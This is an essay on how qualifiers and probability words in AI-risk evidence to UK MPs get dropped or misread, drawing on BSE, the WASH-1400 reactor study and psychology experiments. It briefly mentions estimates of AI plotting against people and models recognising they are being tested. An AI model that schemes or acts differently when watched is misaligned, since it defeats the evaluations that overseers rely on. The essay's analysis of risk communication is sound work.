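According to the one-line summary attached to Koopman's article, a former OpenAI researcher told MPs at the hearing about an Anthropic employee who "considered a five per cent chance" of AI plotting against people. By then the figure had passed from the employee to the researcher, then to the MPs, and then into the summary.

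That line doesn't specify which AI, over what period, or what counts as plotting. The verb is also unclear, since the employee may have believed the chance was 5% or may have been considering whether a 5% chance was acceptable. The first would be an estimate of the danger and the second would be a judgment about how much danger to tolerate, which are the same two things the headline mixed up.

The MPs could question the researcher about the figure but not the employee, the only person who could explain it. Anthropic's representative was on the next panel, so the committee had a chance to ask the employer. This figure and Hubinger's 10% from September are for different events, since an AI could plot against people and fail, but readers who remembered the 10% might have thought that Anthropic's staff had halved their estimate.

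A day later, the chair, Liam Byrne, summed up the evidence in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Byrne heard "disarray" from the companies over the rules needed to keep people safe, and an admission from the officials that the government had not decided how or when to act. Both points are about policy. Byrne gave no figures or test results, leaving out the 5% and everything the companies and the Institute had measured.

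Byrne mentioned whistleblowers' warnings about "the catastrophic risks that lie ahead". Strictly, this means only that there will be risks, though a worried reader could take it to mean that a catastrophe is coming. The committee later opened a long inquiry. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), lists defining acceptable risks first among the gaps to fill.

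Companies can also add qualifiers before any evidence reaches a legislature. Kokotajlo told the MPs that he had felt pressure at OpenAI to "mince my words a bit" in public, and alleged that the company had blocked publication of some internal research and forecasts. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, described resistance there to calling the technology "dangerous", though he left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture may have changed since. If they are right, a legislator can't tell from the wording alone whether a cautious company document reflects weak evidence or an instruction to sound calm.

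### When the qualifiers survived

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. The prime minister read out a letter that the AI Security Institute had written the day before, including the words "highly uncertain". Reading a text aloud is slow, but nobody has to decide which parts to leave out.

The prime minister then added an interpretation of the letter and an absolute principle that humans must stay in control of AI. A government can adopt an absolute principle when the evidence is uncertain, because the principle is a decision about what it will insist on. But people who hear the principle alongside the evidence may think the Institute is just as certain about its findings. They may also take "humans must stay in control" as an assurance that humans will.

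Letters can also preserve qualifiers. On 27 November Byrne asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). The reply kept three of METR's qualifiers. It said that the company was "likely" improving its models about twice as fast as before, that this applied to well-specified tasks, and that METR had estimated "with substantial uncertainty" that most of the speed-up came from using AI.

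Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. It summarised the subject more loosely, as the pace of progress in the most advanced AI and how far AI "may be contributing" to its own improvement. METR had studied one company and one type of task, and said it was unsure whether AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Byrne's "may be contributing" could suggest doubt about whether AI contributed at all. The change is small, and a letter asking for a document doesn't need to restate the findings.

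The dispute was about evidence the MPs could not see. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but said the omitted material could help other developers move faster. Byrne replied that this reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Without that copy, the committee can't tell whether METR's "substantial uncertainty" comes from too little evidence or from plenty of conflicting evidence.

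### BSE and the missing warning

British ministers had dropped a crucial qualifier decades earlier. In 1986 vets identified a new fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The government asked a working party under Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, whether BSE could harm people. The Southwood report of February 1989 concluded that the disease was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, but warned that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this judgement was wrong.

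Politicians and officials repeated the conclusion for years without the warning. In 1990 Donald Acheson, the government's chief medical officer, told the public that everyone could safely eat British beef. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered a burger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government told Parliament that BSE was the most likely cause of a new fatal brain disease in ten young people. The disease, variant CJD, has killed more than 170 people in Britain.

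The Phillips Inquiry, a public inquiry that reported in 2000, found that people had lost sight of Southwood's warning and had cited the Southwood report as if it proved that the risk was remote, when it gave only a provisional opinion. Ministers believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent a panic. The inquiry did not conclude that they had lied, but it judged that their campaign of reassurance was a mistake.

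The reassurance rested on weaker evidence than it seemed to. By 1989 nobody was known to have caught BSE, but similar diseases take years to produce symptoms, so there would probably have been no cases yet even if beef was dangerous. The lack of cases was therefore very little evidence that beef was safe, just as passing a test is little evidence that an AI system is safe if an unsafe system would also pass. Southwood's conclusion relied mainly on a comparison with scrapie, a related disease of sheep that people had lived with for over 200 years without apparent harm. The comparison was a reasonable starting point, but the evidence from BSE itself could hardly confirm or refute it.

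When the Commons Agriculture Committee investigated BSE in 1990, the microbiologist Richard Lacey dissented from the official view and told members that the danger to people could be very great. The committee dismissed his evidence as partly science fiction. Lacey's worst fear, that the country might lose a generation, turned out to be far too pessimistic, but the official view was too optimistic. If the committee had kept both halves of Southwood's conclusion, it could have accepted that harm was unlikely and still insisted on precautions, without having to choose between Lacey and the official view.

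The missing warning also affected what people did. In November 1989 the government went further than Southwood had recommended and banned the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection, including brain and spinal cord, from human food. But the inquiry found that the government had played down how much the ban mattered for public health. Inspectors later found slaughterhouses leaving pieces of spinal cord on carcasses, and workers who had heard for years that there was no real danger had little reason to be thorough.

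### The reactor study and its summary

Readers of Southwood's report could find his warning in it. The American *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400, was misread partly because of its own summary.

Serious reactor accidents were too rare to count, so a team led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen calculated their probability from the sequences of failures that could cause one, such as a pump and then its backup breaking down. The team estimated the probability of each step and combined them. They estimated that a given reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, that is one meltdown every 200 years on average.

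The full report filled several volumes and gave ranges for its estimates. Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared the risk from 100 reactors with more familiar dangers. According to the summary, an accident at one of them that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many, roughly once in a million years. The comparison counted deaths soon after an accident but left out cancer deaths years later.

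Morris Udall, whose House subcommittee held a hearing on the study in 1976, pressed for an outside review, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In its 1978 report, the group said it thought the study's methods were a real advance. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure the study had greatly understated its margin of error. It also said the executive summary described the study poorly and that people had misused the summary.

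In January 1979 the Commission withdrew any endorsement of the summary and announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. The Lewis group had found only that nobody knew the risk as precisely as the study claimed. If the estimate was wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, 100 reactors might have a meltdown every 20 years or every 2,000. But a legislator might easily have taken the Commission's decision to mean that reactors were more dangerous than the study had claimed.

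Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. One accident isn't enough to determine the true rate, but this one began with a small leak of cooling water that the operators misunderstood, and WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk. That finding was more reliable than the study's total and more useful for deciding what to inspect, but anyone who read the study only for its total would have missed it.

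### Recurring misreadings

Four misreadings account for much of the trouble in these cases, though each is sometimes the correct reading.

People hear "not ruled out" as "likely". Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were a precaution and didn't mean the company thought the danger was likely. But some witnesses use cautious language about things they consider likely. Coxon told the council that losing control "could" end in extinction, just after putting the chance of losing control above one half. Because such wording can accompany almost any probability, a listener has to ask for the speaker's estimate.

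People hear "no evidence of harm" as "safe". The phrase meant little about BSE in 1989, because it was too early for human cases to have appeared. An AI company could use the same phrase after six months of testing by specialists or when nobody has tested for the danger.

Refusing to give a number sounds evasive, as Dwyer found in New York. Legislators have some reason to be suspicious, since companies have commercial reasons to withhold alarming figures, and Kokotajlo alleged that OpenAI had blocked the publication of forecasts. Still, "I don't know" is often the most accurate answer about a catastrophe that has never happened. A witness who really has no figure should be able to explain why one is hard to produce. Unlike a general statement about commitment, that explanation gives legislators something to question.

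Finally, people mistake one person's estimate for a measurement. Hubinger's 10% and the employee's 5% were not based on counts of events, but a percentage looks the same whether it comes from 3,000 trials or from someone's judgement. WASH-1400 used both measurement and judgement. Its team had failure records for many pumps and valves but needed judgement to combine them and fill the gaps. With a mixed estimate like this, it is useful to ask which parts were measured.

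Experiments on how people interpret probability words and numbers help explain these errors, but the position of a qualifier probably matters too. Southwood's warning, Hubinger's remark about existing models and Dwyer's statement that no level was acceptable were all separate from the line people repeated. "More likely than not" was kept because Coxon's claim makes no sense without it, and METR's "with substantial uncertainty" reached the committee in the middle of the sentence it qualified. But headlines left out Coxon's "on the current path" even though it began the sentence it qualified.

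## How do people interpret probability words and numbers?

Readers disagree about what "unlikely" means, so a headline that quotes a witness's "unlikely" accurately can still mislead. Psychologists have measured this disagreement for decades, mostly with statements about climate, illness and war rather than AI. Some experiments tested professionals whose work involves reading uncertain reports, and others tested students or members of the public. Legislators resemble both groups because they read many reports but mostly lack statistical training.

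### Intelligence officers and "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence officers warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the report. Their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed when they agreed on the wording of its key sentence.

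Wark's later survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, tested whether this was typical. In it, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon chose a percentage for each of 41 expressions. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of answers were within 10 points of the most common one. "Probably" and "unlikely" easily met this threshold, but "possibly", "could", "might" and "serious possibility" did not. For "serious possibility", only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy officers were close to their group's most common answer.

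Wark reports that policy officers tended to give lower figures than analysts. For "highly likely", their most common answer was 80%, compared with 90% for analysts. But for "serious possibility" it was 70%, compared with 60% for analysts, the reverse of what Kent had found. Wark ran the survey informally and could not rule out collusion within offices, so small differences between the groups don't mean much.

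People outside government disagree about similar phrases. Collins's *Words of estimative probability* reports that Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed about 1,700 people, and respondents' interpretations of "real possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%.

### The UN climate panel's terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tries to prevent such confusion by defining its terms. For example, "very unlikely" means a probability below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the terms as the panel intends. They gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the report's authors meant in each.

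One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time. A third saw the panel's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range. The table below gives the median answers for the first two groups combined and the last two combined.

| Term | Panel's meaning | Median without a range in the text | Median with a range in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
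| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numerical range, readers interpreted the extreme terms as closer to 50% than intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and their median estimate for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely". If legislators read AI reports the same way, they will overestimate the probability of dangers that experts call very unlikely and underestimate the probability of those that experts call very likely.

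Letting readers look up the definitions helped only a little. Printing a range beside each term worked better, reducing the share of answers outside the panel's limits from 53% to 41%. Some of the remaining errors may come from how the sentences were worded, because three of the six sentences about unlikely events contained a double negative, such as "unlikely" followed by "will not".

The main result has held up in larger studies. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* describes interviews with 10,000 people in 24 countries. Of these, 27% interpreted the climate panel's probability terms as intended, and 40% did when they also saw the numbers. Fordham University reports that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme terms.

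Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar online experiment with 924 participants, using the terms and ranges that US intelligence agencies prescribe. Readers' interpretations again matched the official ranges much better when the text included the numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that the scoring penalised readers whose interpretation was narrower than the official range, even when it fell entirely within that range. When they rescored the data, agreement rose for every format but was still highest when the numbers were in the text.

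The two official scales also define "very unlikely" differently. It means 5% to 20% to US intelligence agencies and less than 10% to the climate panel, so a legislator who knows one scale could misread a report that uses the other.

### The same number, opposite conclusions

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon. They could call this "a small chance" or say it is "unlikely". Both phrases fairly describe 20%, but "a small chance" draws attention to the possibility that the model could help, while "unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that it couldn't. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this property of a phrase its directionality.

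To test whether a probability phrase makes people think of reasons for or against an outcome, researchers ask them to complete a sentence. After "There is a chance she will win, because…", people usually give a reason for winning, such as her skill. After "It is uncertain that she will win, because…", they usually give a reason for losing, such as a strong opponent.

The directionality of a probability phrase can change the advice people give. In an experiment by Teigen and Brun, described in the review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, participants advised a patient about a new migraine treatment. Nearly all recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain". People generally take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. A third group saw only a number, and 58% of them recommended the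 treatment.

*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) tested low-probability phrases in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 UK residents read statements containing either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". They gave similar average probabilities, 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". But 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

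Participants also associated the two phrases with different outcomes. They looked at a graph of sea-level projections and picked a rise that fitted the statement. For "unlikely", 60% picked a value that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". A legislator who reads that serious misuse of a model is "unlikely" might therefore think of an outcome that is practically impossible, when the testers meant one with a one-in-five chance.

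Numbers can also direct attention towards an event happening or not happening, although less consistently than words do. In another of the experiments, with 802 people, a probability of 10–33% directed attention to the event happening, much as "a small probability" did. But participants were about equally concerned about climate change whichever wording they read, so directionality doesn't always change how worried people are. Wording also affected how much people thought scientists agreed, which is relevant to trust.

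When a report gives both a word and a number for a probability, their order seems to affect how people interpret them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that compared "unlikely (20% chance)" with "20% chance (unlikely)". People tended to choose outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the range when the word came first, as they did when they saw the word alone, but this tendency disappeared when the number came first.

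### "Cannot rule out"

Tests of how readers interpret the exact words "cannot rule out" are hard to find. A radiology study tested a close equivalent, "metastatic disease cannot be excluded", which means that a scan does not rule out the spread of cancer. Ridley (2016), in *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear*, reports that 115 patients waiting for scans and 59 radiologists rated the chance of cancer implied by ten such phrases. They chose from five bands, the lowest being 0–25%.

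The median answer in both groups was 26–50%, but patients gave somewhat higher answers overall. According to Diagnostic Imaging, patients gave no phrase a lower average rating than this one, but at least half of them still thought it implied more than a 25% chance of cancer. Oddly, patients also rated "probably" metastatic disease as more certain than a plain statement that the findings "represent" it.

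These results may not apply to AI, because patients awaiting a scan have personal reasons to fear the worst. The bands were also too wide to show whether someone who chose the lowest had 1% or 20% in mind. The results also don't show the phrase's direction, meaning whether it makes readers think of reasons for the danger or against it. The phrase contains two negatives, "cannot" and "rule out", and only a sentence-completion test could show which way readers take it.

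US intelligence agencies have given "we cannot rule out" an official meaning. *Iran* (2007), an assessment of that country's nuclear programme by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, uses the phrase for an unlikely or remote event that is worth mentioning because of its consequences. It reserves "might" and "may" for when analysts can't assess the likelihood, usually for lack of good information. By these definitions, Anthropic should have said in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 "may" need stronger safeguards, because the company had not concluded that the danger was remote.

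The same assessment shows how to add a probability to the phrase. Analysts judged with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran had not obtained enough material for a nuclear weapon. In the next sentence, they wrote that they could not rule out that it had obtained a weapon or enough material for one from abroad. A reader who saw both sentences would know which way the evidence pointed.

Records can also show how often a condition is present when an expert says it cannot be ruled out. *Likelihood of Neoplasia for Diagnoses Modified by Probability Terms* checked vets' reports on lymph node samples from dogs and cats. In seven cases, the vets wrote that they could not rule out lymphoma, a cancer, and it was present in two. Diagnoses they called "possible" were correct in 13 of 15 cases, a higher share than those they called "probable". Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the study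 did not test what readers thought the words meant.

### "No evidence of", "can" and "up to"

"No evidence of" is grammatically negative, so Teigen and Brun's work suggests that it would direct attention to the absence of a danger, even when evidence is lacking only because nobody has looked.

Teigen and Petra Filkuková found that people use "can" to describe extreme outcomes, often the highest that could occur, but that listeners think those outcomes are fairly probable. If a tester says that a model "can" write working attack code after it did so once in 100 attempts, a listener may assume that it usually succeeds.

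In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency placed processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category reflects how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) says the announcement caused widespread alarm, largely because this distinction wasn't clear. Similarly, an AI evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous capability without showing how often anyone will use it to cause harm.

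"Up to" gives a maximum, but readers may think the maximum is typical. In a 2012 study for the US Federal Trade Commission, consumers saw a window advertisement that promised savings of "up to 47%" on energy bills. Many thought this meant buyers would usually save about 47%.

Other ways of stating a limit can also make a quantity sound large or small. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that if a product costs between $100 and $150, "more than $100" makes it sound expensive and "less than $150" makes it sound affordable. A company could report the result of 3,000 trials without a failure as "fewer than 1,000 failures per million uses", and a critic could report it as "up to 1,000 failures per million uses". Both phrases give the same upper bound, not the expected number of failures.

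### Counts and percentages

A number avoids disputes about what "unlikely" means, but people still have to reason with it. Suppose 0.1% of conversations with a chatbot are dangerous, and a monitoring system flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. How likely is a flagged conversation to be dangerous?

About 8% of the flagged conversations are dangerous, which surprises most people. Natural frequencies, which are counts out of a named total, make this easier to see. Of 10,000 conversations, 10 are dangerous, and the system flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so 9 of the about 109 flagged conversations are dangerous. The percentages contain the same information, but the reader has to work out how to combine them.

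In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems of this type. The students used correct reasoning 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer later tested 48 doctors on medical versions and found a similar improvement, from 10% to 46%. A 2017 review by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs confirmed that natural frequencies help, but found lower success rates, about 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Since most people get such problems wrong even with natural frequencies, a witness who knows the answer should state it instead of leaving legislators to calculate it.

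Counts can also mislead people, who tend to focus on the number of victims and neglect the total, or denominator. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, students rated a cancer that kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly.

The wording of a risk also affects professionals. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient who might become violent. When the clinicians were told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% when they were told that similar patients had a "20% chance" of violence. The count may have made them picture actual violent patients.

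Stating a risk as a count, such as "three in 1,000 conversations", helps people calculate but can also make the risk feel larger. A legislator may find it more alarming than "0.3% of conversations", though the two are equally accurate. A comparison between two models is misleading if it gives one model's failures as a count and the other's as a percentage, or if it gives counts out of different totals.

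### How people read ranges

Even researchers often misread confidence intervals, the ranges that statisticians report around an estimate. In 2014 Rink Hoekstra, Richard Morey and colleagues showed six false statements about a 95% interval to 442 first-year students, 34 master's students and 118 researchers. The first-year students accepted 3.5 of the statements on average, and the researchers accepted nearly as many. One of the false statements was that there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that particular interval.

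*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes some other mistakes that people without training make. They often assume that every value in a range is equally likely. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, failure rates from zero to 0.1% remain plausible. A rate of zero fits the result best, though the test can't establish that the rate is zero. Someone who assumes that all these rates are equally likely might instead take the middle, 0.05%, as the best estimate.

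People also seem more expert when they give a narrow range than when they give a wide one. With the same evidence, a narrower range is less likely to contain the true value, but people who are less comfortable with numbers tend to assume it is more likely to. An expert who honestly gives a wide range may therefore seem both less knowledgeable and less likely to be right.

Ranges based on judgement can be unreliable even when they come with a precise confidence level. In one study, software developers estimated how long tasks would take, and gave equally wide ranges whether researchers asked them to be 90%, 75% or 50% sure. When an AI expert gives a "90% range" for when some capability will arrive, a legislator could ask how often that expert's earlier ranges contained the true answer.

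### When an AI model does the reading

Some people now learn about safety findings from AI-written summaries, and at least one news account of the New York hearing was AI-assisted. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the probabilities that 19 language models gave for 11 expressions with the combined results of 20 studies of people. The models tended to give higher probabilities than people do, and they disagreed most about "possible". A summary that replaced "possible" with a number or a stronger word could misstate the finding.

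A human average is only a rough standard for judging models. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), another comparison of language models with people, combines several older studies into one value for each expression. In one of those studies, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. A model that always interpreted "likely" as 70% would match the middle of that range but misrepresent many people who use the word.

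### Words or numbers?

Many experts would rather not give numbers. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites a 2015 article in which Alan Barnes observed that Canadian intelligence analysts were reluctant to use them. The analysts thought a figure was hard to calculate when the uncertainty came from lack of knowledge, and they worried that a number would mislead. Given the reaction to Evan Hubinger's 10%, an AI researcher might agree, since some readers could easily have mistaken a personal estimate for a research result.

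Words can also express the view of a group whose members disagree about the exact probability. If one scientist puts the probability of some danger at 70% and another at 90%, both can sign a report that calls it "likely". And some readers find numbers hard to follow.

Kent's colleagues raised similar objections, and he called these colleagues "poets", as opposed to "mathematicians". The poets thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision, and that many readers would ignore the definitions anyway. Kent conceded that many readers would ignore them, but he deplored this.

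The main reply is that vague words add readers' confusion to the experts' doubt, so they don't make a report more honest about uncertainty. A quarter of the readers studied by Budescu and colleagues thought that climate scientists who wrote "very likely" meant a probability below 70%. The researchers found it hard to believe that the scientists had meant this. They call the problem an "illusion of communication", in which people assume everyone understands a term the same way. The two scientists in the example could avoid this illusion by writing "70–90%", which shows their disagreement more clearly than "likely" does.

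Numbers also suit an adviser who wants to stay neutral better than words do. Marianne's advisers split fairly evenly when they saw a number, but the words swayed most of them one way or the other. A scientist who tells a committee that a danger is "unlikely" may be recommending inaction without meaning to. Whoever writes the report may still prefer words, since research on conversations about uncertainty finds that speakers tend to prefer them, while listeners prefer numbers.

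Supporters of numbers disagree about whether to give ranges. Budescu and colleagues recommend printing a numerical range beside each probability term and adjusting its width to the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a decision maker needs a single estimate and an assessment of how much new information could change it. Their main example is the intelligence on whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, for which President Obama's advisers gave a range of probabilities.

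Suppose two equally credible experts put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20% and 60%. A legislature that has to vote today can reasonably act as if the chance were 40%, and the experts' disagreement doesn't affect that vote. But if a three-month study could show which expert is right, the disagreement is a reason to postpone the vote. The legislature could judge whether waiting is worthwhile from Friedman and Zeckhauser's second figure, but not from a range alone.

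Testers who have measured a failure rate have little reason to describe it in words, because they already have the count, the number of trials and an upper bound. Words are easier to justify when no one can give a well-supported probability. Kent proposed reserving "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never qualifying it, which would have ruled out "serious possibility." But in ordinary speech "possible" can also mean fairly improbable, as Kent admitted, and Wark's survey found no consensus on its meaning even among professionals. A witness who has no figure should therefore say so outright rather than rely on "possible" to convey it.

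## Does admitting uncertainty cost an expert trust?

A witness who truthfully answers "I don't know" may still annoy the committee, as Morgan Dwyer found in New York. Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty does more lasting harm by making people stop believing them. Psychologists have tested this in dozens of experiments, mostly with members of the public who read about statistics, vaccines or the climate. The average loss of trust is small or zero, but some ways of admitting uncertainty reduce trust much more than others.

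### The case for sounding certain

Some people who want urgent limits on AI think researchers' careful language is wrong for politics. They argue that politicians hear every day from people who sound sure of themselves, so they can easily put off acting on a warning full of qualifications. In their view, an overconfident public statement damages credibility mainly with technical specialists, who don't write the laws. They also think the stakes justify the simplification, and that anyone who wants the details can look them up.

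People who want to reassure legislators also worry that a company may sound as if it is hiding something when it calls its model "probably" safe.

Scholars in other fields share these fears. The US National Academies reported that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty" and may attribute it to poor science. Osman and colleagues argued that the push for openness about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good". Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues quote both in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which tests whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust.

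The campaigners are probably right that hedging limits how far a warning spreads. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) found in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* that science posts spread less online when they express uncertainty. A hedged warning may therefore reach fewer legislators, whether or not those who read it trust the author.

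### Ranges and vague statements

In their first experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Everyone saw a single estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

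| What people read | Average trust in the number | Average trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust in the number after people saw a range could have been due to chance, but the larger drop after the vague statement could not.

Three more experiments gave similar results, and pooling all four showed that ranges slightly reduce trust in the number. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random person who saw only the number has about a 54% chance of trusting it more than a random person who saw a range, where 50% would mean no difference. The chance is about 65% when the other person saw the vague statement. The range had practically no effect on trust in the source, and the vague statement reduced it slightly.

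A slight loss of trust in the number is reasonable. Someone who had assumed that the government counts every unemployed person should trust the figure a little less after learning that it is an estimate. The vague statement probably reduced trust more because it set no limit on the error. The range extended about 5% either side of the estimate, but readers of the vague version couldn't know that "somewhat" meant 5% and not 50%.

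People noticed that a range meant uncertainty, but they hardly noticed how much. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the range did not make the number seem significantly more uncertain, perhaps because the participants had nothing to compare the range with. The policymakers Vivalt and Coville studied also tended to ignore the width of a range.

Adding only the word "estimated" to a number didn't reduce trust, but it didn't make people think the number was uncertain either. A witness who adds only that word has told the truth but hasn't conveyed the uncertainty.

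The researchers repeated the test on the BBC's live news website on 15 October 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment, which gave the rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers in the final sample, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain than those who saw the plain number, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. The BBC test did not include a vague statement like the one that had lowered trust in the earlier online test. The readers had chosen to take part, and most already thought well of the statisticians.

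A larger study of COVID-19 statistics supports the main result. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested 10,519 people and found that giving a range may slightly reduce trust in the number but does not affect trust in the source. Scimex reports in *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* that the participants came from 12 countries and that vague statements reduced both kinds of trust.

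Results vary between countries. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary of a health study made Norwegians trust the information less, but the effect on Americans was smaller and could have been due to chance.

*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. This counts against both the hope that admitting uncertainty will earn trust by itself and the fear that it will destroy trust.

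A tester who reports a measured failure rate can add a range for the true rate and should expect to lose little trust by doing so. A witness who has no figure for the risk of catastrophe can't give a range, and "I don't know" is closer to the vague statement. Van der Bles and colleagues also tested only uncertainty about past and present facts, and they note that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to accept.

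### Disagreement and weak evidence

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, sorted 68 experiments with 38,947 participants by the kind of uncertainty in the message. Disagreement among experts or between studies accounted for most of the negative effects on belief, credibility or willingness to follow advice, and never had a positive effect. Expressing uncertainty as a range or probability never had a negative effect. Admitting a gap in knowledge helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Few studies tested a reminder that future research might change the conclusion.

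A later analysis of 43 articles was less favorable to ranges and probabilities. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) found that ranges and probabilities slightly worsened people's attitudes, about as much as disagreement did, but that neither kind of uncertainty affected credibility. The two reviews are easier to reconcile if people can still believe an expert while becoming less keen on the expert's recommendations.

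Disagreement between experts may be especially damaging because it gives the audience a reason to think a claim is false, whereas a range indicates only that the number could be somewhat different. In a medical scenario in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, people gave doctors who contradicted each other an average credibility score of 51, compared with 62 for doctors whose information was ambiguous.

Committees often invite witnesses because they disagree, so a panel could lose credibility even if each witness gives a careful range. Jacob Coxon's estimate of more than half and Alex Turner's of one in three might sound like a dispute about whether AI is dangerous, even though both think the danger is very high.

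In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, people who learned that evidence was of low or uncertain quality trusted it less and used it less in their decisions. Giving a reason for the rating made no difference. This matters for AI because the most important caveats are often about the quality of a test, such as whether the model recognised that it was being tested. But legislators ought to rely less on a poor test, and a witness who leaves out its weakness to keep their trust misleads them.

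Explaining the limits of a forecast may increase trust. Gustafson and Rice describe one experiment on earthquake risk in which people trusted scientists more when the estimate came with an explanation of its limitations. An earthquake forecast is more like a warning about AI than an unemployment figure is, though seismologists have records of past earthquakes to work from.

### When a confident claim proves wrong

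Most of these experiments ended before anyone could find out whether the expert was right. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues published two experiments in 2007 that tested how people judge trial witnesses who turn out to be wrong. An error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about that point, and afterward the less confident witness could seem the more credible of the two. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people judge a witness's calibration, meaning how well the witness's confidence matches the facts. If so, it is better for a witness to sound sure about what is well established and unsure about the rest than to hedge everything equally.

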